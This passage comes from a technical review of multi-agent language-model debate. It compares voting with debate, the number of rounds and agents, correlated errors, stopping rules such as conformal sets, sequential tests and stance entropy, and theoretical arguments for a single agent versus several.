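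Where accuracy does rise, it is probably because a vote among more answers is more reliable, even without discussion. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a plain vote among five separate samples solved 56.8 per cent of the mathematics problems and a debate among five agents solved 57.0 per cent, a difference of one problem in 500.

In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of debaters and the number of voters separately. Two agents running on different models debate, and a larger group votes if they cannot agree. Debates with more than two agents used many more tokens for about the same accuracy. Raising the number of voters from three to seven improved accuracy from 53.0 to 56.6 per cent on GPQA and from 86.2 to 86.6 per cent on MMLU. Replacing a five-agent vote with a five-agent debate lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on GPQA and left it level on MMLU, where the debate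 used more than twice as many tokens. The GPQA scores are consistent with a set of 198 questions, on which the gain from extra voters would be about seven questions.

### Adding rounds

Kaesberg and colleagues tested three agents with simple voting on StrategyQA. Accuracy declined slightly as they raised the number of rounds before the vote from one to nine, then rose suddenly at ten. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy declined between one round and five.

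In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that a majority vote on agents' first answers scored higher on average than debate among the same agents, and that scores fell as the debate got longer. Five agents answered questions from seven benchmarks, and during debate each agent could read all the others' responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9 per cent, compared with 73.8 after two rounds of debate, 71.1 after three and 70.5 after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.3, 67.9 and 67.6.

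A longer discussion can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as happened on one of the legal questions. The agents had to decide whether an article of law supports the statement that someone who holds a property as security for a debt bears its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. The article assigns the costs to that person but does not mention contracts. In the first round, all three agents correctly said that the article supports the statement. In the second, one agent objected that the article does not mention contracts, the other two repeated the objection, and the group changed its answer.

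Kaesberg and colleagues tried a different kind of extra round, showing an agent the group's final answer and asking whether it agreed. On StrategyQA, agents rejected about 70 per cent of answers when they saw only the answer, but about 10 per cent when they could also read the discussion. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the discussion helped agents understand the answer, but agents would also reject fewer answers if the discussion had merely persuaded them. When agents that disagreed wrote a replacement, results on the two reasoning tasks got worse in about 3 per cent of cases.

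Some evidence favours more rounds. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 GPQA questions, and accuracy rose until the fourth round and then levelled off. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) used debate to turn written problems into mathematical optimisation models. One round raised accuracy on a benchmark of complex problems from 54.1 to 79.3 per cent. On a benchmark of industrial problems, accuracy improved up to the third round, while on simpler problems the later rounds sometimes lowered it.

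Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count rounds. In the debates of Du and colleagues, the first round is the agents' separate answers, so two rounds contain one exchange. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, the separate answers are round zero, and the large gain came from the first exchange. Kaesberg's agents speak in turn by default, so the second speaker reads the first speaker's answer during round one. When rounds are counted the same way, any benefit in several of these studies comes mostly from the first exchange. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), for example, two different models exchanged feedback between one and five times, and accuracy was highest, at 79.7 per cent, after a single exchange. With more exchanges, one of the models sometimes got stuck in a loop.

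Another reason long debates fail more often is that agents agree quickly on easy questions, so most long debates are about hard ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures*, 24.3 per cent of debates ended after one round, and the published counts imply that about 90 per cent of those were correct, compared with about 45 per cent of the longer ones. Experiments that set the number of rounds in advance are therefore better evidence of the effect of length, but they seldom run for many rounds. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that many studies report results only up to three or four rounds.

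### Independent first drafts

In the default setup of Kaesberg and colleagues, the first agent writes a draft and the others respond to it. The agents tended to agree with the draft and often polished it instead of proposing solutions based on their own personas. Kaesberg and colleagues tried two remedies on StrategyQA. In the first, all-agents drafting, every agent writes its own solution before reading any other, and the discussion then continues as usual. In the second, collective improvement, the agents also draft separately, but in each later round they see only the solutions from the previous round. Collective improvement closely resembles the debates of Du and colleagues.

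According to the paper, all-agents drafting raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but its average scores, 58.3 and 62.8, differ by 4.5 points. The thesis gives the gain as 4.5. Collective improvement raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 65.7. Both methods also made the final answers less similar to one another.

Prompting agents to be more critical reduced the similarity of their answers as much as collective improvement did but added only 1.1 points, so variety alone did not produce the gain. Letting agents share their reasoning but not their solutions made the answers more alike and lowered the score by 6.4 points. The successful methods added answers that no other agent had influenced, while the critical prompt pushed agents to disagree even without a reason.

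*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents lose by reading each other's responses. Three agents debated for three rounds with each of three small open-weight models. In the control, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for as many rounds without seeing one another's responses. With two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers, and the gain with the third was too small to be certain. The agents were also unanimously wrong more often after debate than in the control, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

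Much of the influence happened before the agents had reasoned about what they read. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other responses. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65 per cent of the agents that went on to change their answer already gave the new one at that point, against 22 per cent in the control. The reasoning they wrote afterwards often justified a choice they had already made. In twelve-round debates, the three agents' answers became so closely linked that they were worth little more than one independent opinion.

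Li and colleagues found the same problem by examining 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. They attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes. In another 17, some agent had given the right answer during the debate, but the final selection missed it. A better voting rule could help only with those 17.

### Three agents and two rounds

Three agents and two rounds is a common fixed setting, which Du and colleagues used in 2023 and Li and colleagues kept for their benchmark. The newer experiments give some support to using it as a default that takes little compute. Two rounds, as Du and colleagues count them, include one exchange between agents, and that exchange brings most of the benefit where there is any. Three agents are the smallest group that always produces a majority on a question with two answers.

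The experiments are too small to show that three agents is the best group size. If each agent is right 60 per cent of the time and votes independently, going from three agents to five raises the accuracy of a majority vote by only 3.5 points. Kaesberg and colleagues chose sample sizes that give a margin of error of 5 points, which is larger than that gain. The gain would be even smaller if the agents tended to make the same mistakes.

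A designer with spare compute would do better to collect more separate first answers, which require no rereading, than to add rounds. The exception is difficult work like the industrial problems in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, where a third round still helped, although extra rounds could harm easier problems. Because no fixed number of rounds suits both, there is a case for stopping rules applied during the discussion.

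## Rules for ending a discussion, and how they were tested

No fixed number of rounds suits both easy and hard questions, so many frameworks end a discussion when there are signs that another round would change nothing or that the current answer is right. Most stopping rules measure whether the group has settled on an answer, and are based on the assumption that settled answers tend to be right.

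### Five signals and how they fail

An agent can write a token such as AgentVerse's "[Agree]" without actually agreeing. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured how much such reports depend on the prompt. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions about political and social issues, labelling each reply on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". When told to seek common ground, they labelled 71 to 96 per cent of replies "strongly agree", depending on the models. When told to stress-test the other's position, they gave that label to 10 to 19 per cent. The agents' final choices matched their first ones in at least 92 per cent of comparisons, so the labels followed the instructions far more than the agents' positions.

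Comparing the agents' final answers avoids this problem, because a polite reply doesn't change which option an agent chose. But agents can still agree on a wrong answer, and a program that looks for identical text will miss answers that differ only in wording. To catch those matches, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a judge. The judge is told to treat aliases, abbreviations and spelling variants as the same answer, but not a different name, date or number, or an answer that only partly overlaps. If the agents never agree, a moderator picks the most likely answer from all the rounds. The judge's instructions suit short factual answers, but two business plans would almost never count as agreeing, because they nearly always overlap only in part.

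A judge can instead score how closely the agents agree, for example from 0 to 1. This works on free text and allows for partial agreement, but it requires an extra call per round. It fails when the judge gives nearly every discussion a high score.

A discussion can also end when the answers stop changing. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to groups of agents that grade other models' work. After each round, the method counts how many judges are right on each item and fits a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to the counts, which allows for two kinds of judge behaviour, such as attentive and inattentive. It then compares the fitted distribution with the previous round's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions), and ends the debate once the distribution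 stops changing. The published formula counts correct judgements, which requires an answer key, and it describes many items at once. It therefore seems better suited to choosing a round limit on test data than to ending one live discussion. A stability rule can also end a debate while the agents still disagree, because agents that keep opposite answers are stable.

The fallback is a fixed cap on rounds, which limits computation but does not depend on the state of the discussion. Raising the cap can lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues raised it from four rounds to six in HCP-MAD, the two-agent debate system with a vote as backup, accuracy on MMLU stayed at 86.3 per cent, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 54.0 to 50.0 per cent, a difference of about eight questions.

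### Why unanimous answers can be wrong

Suppose that three agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3 per cent of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7 per cent. A unanimous answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.927.$$

Now suppose that on 20 per cent of questions all three share one misconception and are wrong together. To keep the same 70 per cent overall, each agent must be right on 0.7/0.8 = 87.5 per cent of the remaining questions, where errors are again independent. A unanimous answer is now right with probability

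$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.875^3}{0.8 \times 0.875^3 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 + 0.2} = \frac{0.5359}{0.7375} \approx 0.727.$$

One agent alone is right 70 per cent of the time, so a unanimous answer is less than 3 percentage points more likely to be right. The group is also unanimous on 74 per cent of questions instead of 37, so a user sees unanimous answers twice as often but has less reason to trust them.

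Adding agents makes this worse. With five agents and independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 98.6 per cent of the time. With the shared misconception, it is right only 67.2 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent. The larger group still agrees on every question that triggers the misconception, but on the others it is more likely that at least one agent will make an error and prevent unanimity.

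Real models fall between these two cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The right label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 (90.9 per cent). If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99 per cent. Human readers also disagree about some of the pairs, so a few of the errors may be defensible readings.

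Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

This number cannot exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, however many judges join the panel. The worked example above implies a correlation of 0.58, which is higher than Kohli measured between different models. Role-based frameworks usually use copies of a single model, which probably share more errors than different models do.

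The same pattern appears on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so using better models will not necessarily make agreement a more reliable sign that an answer is correct.

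One model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 sampled answers. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 samples for 77 per cent of its results, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the corresponding error rate to 28 per cent. GPT-4.1 is an older model that got about half of the GPQA questions wrong, so a stronger model would give fewer consistent wrong answers in total.

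Mixing models from different developers, the usual way to reduce shared errors, may help less than the drop in correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of open-weight models on true-or-false claims, mostly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. As in the earlier calculation for two agents, this share depends on the models' error rates as well as on the correlation, so replacing a model with a less accurate one from another family can cancel the benefit.

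Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. The program asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, it caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

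Multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model fails on the same question in other kinds of work. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that at least one model answered almost every multiple-choice GPQA question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on some. With four options and so many models, at least one will usually guess right, but models writing their own answers have no options to guess from.

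### Conformal social choice

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes conformal social choice, a method that leaves the debate unchanged and adds a decision about whether to trust the result. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one, and determines the size of that set using questions with known answers.

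Three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. In each round every model gives a probability for each option, and the program averages them into a group probability $P(y)$ for each option $y$. Before the system goes into use, the same debate runs on $n$ questions with known answers. For each one, the program records the score $1 - P(\text{correct answer})$, which is high when the group gave the correct answer little weight. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept. On a new question, the set contains every option with

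$$P(y) \ge 1 - \hat q.$$

If the set has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

For example, with 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.90, so any option with an average probability of at least 10 per cent stays in the set. On a new question, the three models give option A probabilities of 80, 75 and 85 per cent, and option B 15, 20 and 10 per cent. All three give A the highest probability, so a consensus rule would stop and answer A. But B's average is 15 per cent, so the conformal set is {A, B} and the question goes to a person.

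At a round chosen in advance, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer on at least $1-\alpha$ of questions, provided that the new questions resemble the calibration questions. This guarantee holds even if the models' stated probabilities are poor, because poor probabilities make the sets larger. It does not ensure that an answer is right when the set contains only one, and it does not cover a system that stops at the first round to produce a single-answer set. Wang and colleagues test that early-stopping version but claim no guarantee for it. Across all their fixed-round tests, the sets contained the correct answer 93.0 to 97.6 per cent of the time, with a target of 95.

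In the same study, models using plain consensus reached unanimity after 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro. When they agreed before the last round, accuracy ranged from 67.9 per cent in law to 94.9 per cent in mathematics.

Agreement reached through discussion was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer than agreement between separate first answers. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 questions, and 469 of those (23.9 per cent) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The printed counts imply that only about 5 per cent of the questions on which they agreed from the start ended that way. Disputed questions are harder, so the gap does not show that discussion caused the errors.

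At the last round, the conformal method would have referred 81.9 per cent of the unanimous wrong answers to a person, because their conformal sets held more than one option. It would also have referred 31.9 per cent of the unanimous right answers. A much simpler rule, which accepts an answer only if the group gives it a probability of at least 95 per cent, stopped 79.4 per cent of the wrong answers and 26.8 per cent of the right ones. By these figures, about 95.7 per cent of the unanimous answers that the conformal method accepted were right, compared with 95.4 per cent for the simpler rule, which accepted more of them. A user who only needs to decide whether to act or refer could use the simpler rule. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the person who takes over.

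The system's usefulness varies by subject. Its early-stopping version answered 98.2 per cent of mathematics questions by itself but only 6.2 per cent of law questions. It was 90.0 per cent accurate on the law questions it settled before the last round, 22 points above consensus, because it had declined nearly all the others. In mathematics it flagged only 11.4 per cent of the unanimous wrong answers, so it offered little protection where the models were most confident.

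### The sequential probability ratio test

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts Abraham Wald's test for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. The hypotheses are that the agents have not converged ($H_0$), so another round is worthwhile, and that they have converged ($H_1$), so the debate may stop. After each round $r$, a judge gives a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' positions align.

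Calibration debates provide two probability curves, $f_0$ for the scores that appear when agents have not converged and $f_1$ for the scores that appear when they have. After $R$ rounds, the program adds up the evidence so far:

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

The rule stops the debate and accepts the group's answer if the total $\Lambda_R \ge \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, and stops it and reports no consensus if $\Lambda_R \le \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of declaring convergence wrongly and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing it. With both at 5 per cent, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94. If the total stays between them, the debate continues for at most eight rounds in all.

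One of Morandi's calibrations uses beta distributions, which are curves on the range from 0 to 1, with an average score of 0.37 without convergence and 0.67 with it. The evidence from a single score is then

$$\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} \approx -0.58 + 2.5\log s - 3\log(1-s).$$

Suppose the judge gives 0.65 after the first round. That score is about 4.5 times as likely if the agents have converged as if they have not, so it adds 1.50 to the total, and the debate continues. A score of 0.70 after the second round adds 2.14. The total is now 3.64, above the upper threshold, so the debate stops. If the second score had been 0.40, it would have subtracted 1.34, leaving a total of 0.16, and the debate would have gone to a third round. A first score of 0.85 would have added 4.71 and ended the debate after one round.

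In simulations that drew scores from these curves, the test needed 2.38 rounds on average and picked the right hypothesis 98.3 per cent of the time. Morandi chose the curves to produce round counts of about that size, so the simulation shows little about real debates. The simulation also drew each score independently, whereas real agents have read one another's earlier answers. When Morandi added a strong correlation between rounds, the error rates rose from under 2 per cent to about 7 per cent, above the 5 per cent target.

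The test with real models used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Morandi calibrated it differently, fitting $f_0$ to debates that ended in a wrong answer and $f_1$ to debates that ended in a right one.

| Task | Method | Accuracy (per cent) | Rounds | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Vote of three answers | 99.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
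| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0 | 5.00 | 15.0 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0 | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | Vote of three answers | 94.4 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8 | 5.00 | 15.0 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2 | 7.99 | 32.0 |

On GSM8K, the test used about a quarter of the calls of a fixed debate, but it used more than the vote and scored 2 points lower. On MMLU, it ran to the cap on 99.5 per cent of questions. The judge's average score there was 0.95 for debates that ended with a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended with a right one, so its scores did not indicate whether an answer was correct. With about 200 questions per task, none of the accuracy differences is large enough to rule out chance.

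The calibration set had only 40 questions per task. If the agents are right on 99 per cent of GSM8K questions, 40 questions should produce fewer than one wrong debate on average, so the curve for wrong debates must rest on almost no data. Calibration can still be useful as a warning. On MMLU the two curves were nearly identical, so a user would have known in advance not to rely on the judge.

### Swaps and deadlocks in HCP-MAD

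HCP-MAD needs no calibration because it looks only at how two agents' answers move. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B first answer separately, and if the answers match, the system stops. Otherwise the two debate and answer again, which leads to one of these outcomes:

- If the answers now match, the system returns the shared answer.
- If the agents have swapped answers twice in a row (A and B, then B and A, then A and B), the debate ends and a larger group votes.
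- If both have kept their different answers twice in a row, the debate also ends and the group votes.
- If the debate reaches its round limit, the group votes.
- In all other cases, the agents debate for another round.

Both counters reset to zero when the pattern breaks. A plain consensus rule would let such a pair run to the cap, and a rule that checks for stable answers would treat the deadlock as a finished discussion. HCP-MAD treats both patterns as evidence that these two agents have nothing more to contribute.

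On MMLU, 80.1 per cent of questions ended at the first comparison, with 92.2 per cent accuracy and 980 tokens each. Another 14.3 per cent ended after debate, with 64.3 per cent accuracy and 5,695 tokens each, and the remaining 5.6 per cent were decided by vote. As in the conformal experiment, agreement between separate answers was a much better sign of a correct answer than agreement after discussion, although the debated questions were also harder.

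Stopping at the first match halved the tokens per question, from 3,951 to 1,977, and left accuracy on MMLU about the same (86.3 per cent against 86.4). The rules for ending the debate reduced tokens by 28 per cent on MMLU and 11 per cent on GPQA. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.5 points on GPQA (about five questions). This comparison appears to cover all the debate's ending rules together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the counters for swaps and deadlocks. With a limit of four rounds, those counters could cut only the last round or two.

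Accuracy depends heavily on using two different models. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pair with two copies of one model, accuracy fell to 82.8 per cent on MMLU and from 54.0 to 48.0 per cent on GPQA. This is compatible with the small effect Gorbett and colleagues found when they compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families, because even the same-family pairs contained two different models.

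### Stance entropy and its judge

Requiring unanimity becomes impractical as groups grow, because one dissenting agent can keep everyone talking. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, replace it with a measure of how spread out the agents' answers are. If a share $p_i$ of the agents choose option $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

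which is 0 when all agents agree and reaches its maximum, $H_{\max}$, when every option has equal support. The debate ends when $H$ falls below

$$\theta = H_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-0.14\,n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. Bilgin and colleagues chose the value 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on 100 separate MMLU questions. If the entropy never falls far enough, the program looks for a majority, and failing that, it chooses the answer that the agents stated with most confidence.

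With three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. With seven agents the threshold rises to 1.25, and a four-to-three split, at 0.99, ends the debate. A split of four, two and one, at 1.38, does not end it, although the leading answer is further ahead, because entropy measures how votes are spread across the answers, not the size of the lead.

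The formula becomes very lenient with many options, because $H_{\max}$ grows with their number. With ten options and five agents, the threshold is 1.67, so a split of two, two and one, which has an entropy of 1.52, ends the debate even though the top two answers are tied. This helps to explain why the rule saved most on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options.

The table gives results for seven agents on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, averaged over five runs. The token counts include only text the models wrote, not text they reread.

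| Rule | Phi-4-mini accuracy | Phi-4-mini tokens | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 39.0 | 395 | 40.4 | 458 |
| First majority | 43.2 | 4,801 | 46.4 | 2,602 |
| Unanimity | 43.0 | 6,727 | 46.6 | 4,119 |
| Stance entropy | 45.0 | 3,150 | 47.0 | 1,860 |
| Judge | 45.2 | 4,550 | 46.8 | 5,418 |

The stance entropy rule used 34 and 29 per cent fewer tokens than stopping at the first majority. Its accuracy was 1.8 and 0.6 points higher, which is within the variation between runs. On StrategyQA, where the only answers are yes and no, it used slightly more tokens than the majority rule and was no more accurate. The single agent used between an eighth and a quarter as many tokens as the group that used the fewest, and scored about 6 points lower. These experiments did not include a vote among separate samples using the same number of tokens.

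The judge in the last row is GPT-5 mini. If the agents disagree after the first round, it scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual grounding, logical structure and how well the argument handles objections. The program averages the scores of the agents supporting each answer and records the answer with the highest average. After a second round, the judge scores the arguments again. If the same answer has the highest average both times, the program selects it. Otherwise, it uses the majority rule.

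The judge, GPT-5 mini, helped weak agents most. On MMLU, three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 67.2 per cent with the judge and 60.4 with the majority rule, while a single copy scored 55.0. But GPT-5 mini is much stronger than the agents it judged, so it may recognise the right answer without needing their arguments. On CUAD, a set of questions about contracts, it scored 83.4 per cent answering alone and 64.8 when judging three Phi-4-mini agents. It therefore makes sense to try asking a strong judge the question directly before using it to judge other agents.

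### Savings, costs and requirements

The savings are not directly comparable because the baselines and units in the table differ. The call counts for the two rules that Wang and colleagues tested can be calculated from the printed averages if unresolved questions run for all four rounds.

| Rule | Compute saved | Accuracy | Labelled data | Judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain consensus | 4.5 calls instead of 12 in mathematics, 6.2 in law | 94.9 and 67.9 per cent on questions ended early | None | No | Must be comparable |
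| Conformal | 4.0 calls instead of 12 in mathematics, 11.7 in law | 94.6 and 90.0 per cent on questions ended early | About 400 to 700 questions per subject | No | Fixed list |
| Sequential test | 4.1 calls instead of 15 on GSM8K, but 32 on MMLU | 2.0 points lower, 0.4 higher | 40 debates per task | Every round | Any form |
| HCP-MAD's debate rules | 28 per cent of tokens on MMLU, 11 on GPQA | 0.3 and 2.5 points higher | None | No | Must be comparable |
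| Stance entropy | 29 to 34 per cent of written tokens on MMLU-Pro | 0.6 to 1.8 points higher | 100 questions | No | Fixed list |

HCP-MAD's approach is the most practical default when answers are short and easy to compare, because it needs no labelled data and gets most of its savings from comparing separate first answers. Adding a confidence threshold is more worthwhile in a system that acts on its answers without review, but tuning the threshold well requires labelled data.

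### Replacing "[Agree]" on open-ended work

None of these rules has been tested on long documents or plans. Conformal sets and stance entropy need a fixed list of answers, so they do not apply directly. The sequential test would be the easiest to adapt, because its judge can score any text. A designer could calibrate it for plans using debates in which the agents clearly did or did not agree, which is how Morandi first describes the method. The test would then detect agreement, not quality, and the MMLU result suggests checking first that the judge's scores separate the two groups of debates.

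Giving a judge the reviewers' replies would probably be little better than relying on "[Agree]". In Qian's experiment, an outside model that saw only a reply and the argument it answered gave the same agreement label as the agent 82 to 92 per cent of the time. The replies read as agreement even though the agents' positions had hardly moved, so the judge should compare positions instead.

Each reviewer could state its position on a few specific points before reading anyone else's. For AgentVerse's hydrogen station, these might be the site, the storage pressure and the largest cost. A judge with instructions like those in *Understanding Communication Failures* could compare the short answers, and HCP-MAD's counters could then end the discussion if the reviewers keep swapping positions or repeating them. ChatDev already uses a related rule, which stops the discussion after two successive revisions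 leave the code unchanged.

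## Theoretical arguments for and against splitting a problem among agents

Theorists start from different assumptions and reach opposite conclusions about splitting a problem among agents. Some prove that a single agent can always do at least as well as several agents with the same information. Others show that a model can finish a very long task only if a program cuts it into small steps and checks each one.

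### The case for a single agent

Tran and Kiela start from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $C$ the full context of a single agent, including its reasoning so far. In a group, some agents read $C$ and write messages $M = g(C)$, where $g$ may involve chance, and another agent answers from $M$ alone. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ is the number of bits by which reading $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $C$,

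$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

Suppose $C$ holds two random binary digits and the question is whether they differ. A reader of $C$ knows the answer $Y$, so $I(Y;C)$ is 1 bit. If the message $M$ reports only the first digit, its reader can only guess, and $I(Y;M)$ is 0. A message stating whether the digits differ would lose no information about $Y$. No message based only on $C$ can give its reader more information about $Y$ than $C$ does.

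The same holds for errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any method of answering can reach when it sees only $X$. Then $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$, because a reader of $C$ can write the message $M$ exactly as the group would have and then apply the best method of answering from $M$. This gives an error rate of $P_e(M)$, and the best method of answering from $C$ can do no worse.

According to Anchan and Sen, an earlier version of a paper by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi shows that no network of agents can outperform a central decision maker who knows everything the agents know, unless some agent receives new information.

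### What the inequality leaves out

$P_e$ describes an ideal reader with unlimited computation. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so a message that lists them adds no information, but it would still help a reader who has only a minute to find them. The same logic would make chain of thought worthless, because a model works out its reasoning from the question. The proof includes no thinking budget, although Tran and Kiela present the argument as one about equal budgets.

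The inequality also compares $C$ with $M$ alone, but in the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, every prompt repeats the question beside the other agents' answers. An agent that sees both has as much information as one that sees $C$, so the inequality gives neither system an advantage. It matters more for handovers such as those in AgentVerse's tool tasks, where agents receive their sub-tasks without the discussion that produced them.

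*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to successive rounds of debate and concludes that the agents' answers cannot gain information about the evidence from one round to the next. Its proof assumes that each round's answers depend only on the previous round's, which is false if the prompt repeats the evidence. The paper also proves that information can grow when an agent gets direct access to the evidence again.

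Agents that fetch something new fall outside the argument altogether, since a search result is not a function of $C$. Tran and Kiela exclude tools from their study. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two ways in which a planner can improve. If $H$ is everything the planner currently holds, its chance of failure is

$$V(H) + e(H),$$

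where $V(H)$ is the lowest failure rate that $H$ allows and $e(H)$ is the extra risk from using $H$ badly. In their example, a service centre has capacity for eleven of twelve appointments, and an outside provider could take the last one. If the reports do not name a provider, a critic can notice that the plan is one short, which reduces $e$. But only a new look at the records can supply the name, which reduces $V$.

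The content of agents' messages matters as well as their length. Suppose two specialists each know the one time slot, out of 100, at which their provider is free, and the plan works only if the slots match. Each may report one digit of the slot number, from 00 to 99. If both report the tens digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks of the records. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot can fit both, and two checks settle it. This follows from a general result by Ao and colleagues, and it supports giving identical agents different instructions about what to report, rather than different expertise.

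*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) divides the loss in communication into what the sender leaves out, what the receiver fails to take in, and what the receiver takes in but does not use. A good message can therefore still fail, and two receivers of the same message can lose different amounts. Tran and Kiela's proof covers only what the sender leaves out.

Their theory allows for models that read their context imperfectly. They write $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ for the context that a model effectively uses at degradation level $\alpha$. The inequality guarantees that $C$ is at least as informative as $M$, but not that $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ is. They therefore predicted that groups would catch up with a single agent as degradation grew, and a group did overtake the single agent when they masked or replaced 70 per cent of the tokens. If both systems read the same corrupted text, as the set-up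 suggests, the group's messages are a function of that text, so an ideal single reader would still have done at least as well. The group's lead would then come from the way real models process corrupted text.

### Debate among identical agents

Choi and colleagues, whose experiments favoured voting over debate, also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and on average it gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives the correct answer after round $t$, and $\alpha_{t-1}$ all the agents' weights before that round. Then

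$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1},$$

provided that the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. A sequence with this property is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

For example, if five agents each give the correct answer a weight of 6 and a wrong one a weight of 4, each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five answers are correct. Adding the three correct and two wrong answers to the weights gives 9 and 6, so the probability of a correct answer is still 60 per cent. If four answers are correct, it rises to 67 per cent, and if two are, it falls to 53 per cent.

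The theorem concerns each agent's expected belief, so the accuracy of a majority vote can still change. In this example, the vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 67.5 per cent after one round. The agents have all read the same answers, so their beliefs move together, and the vote loses slightly more accuracy in bad debates than it gains in good ones.

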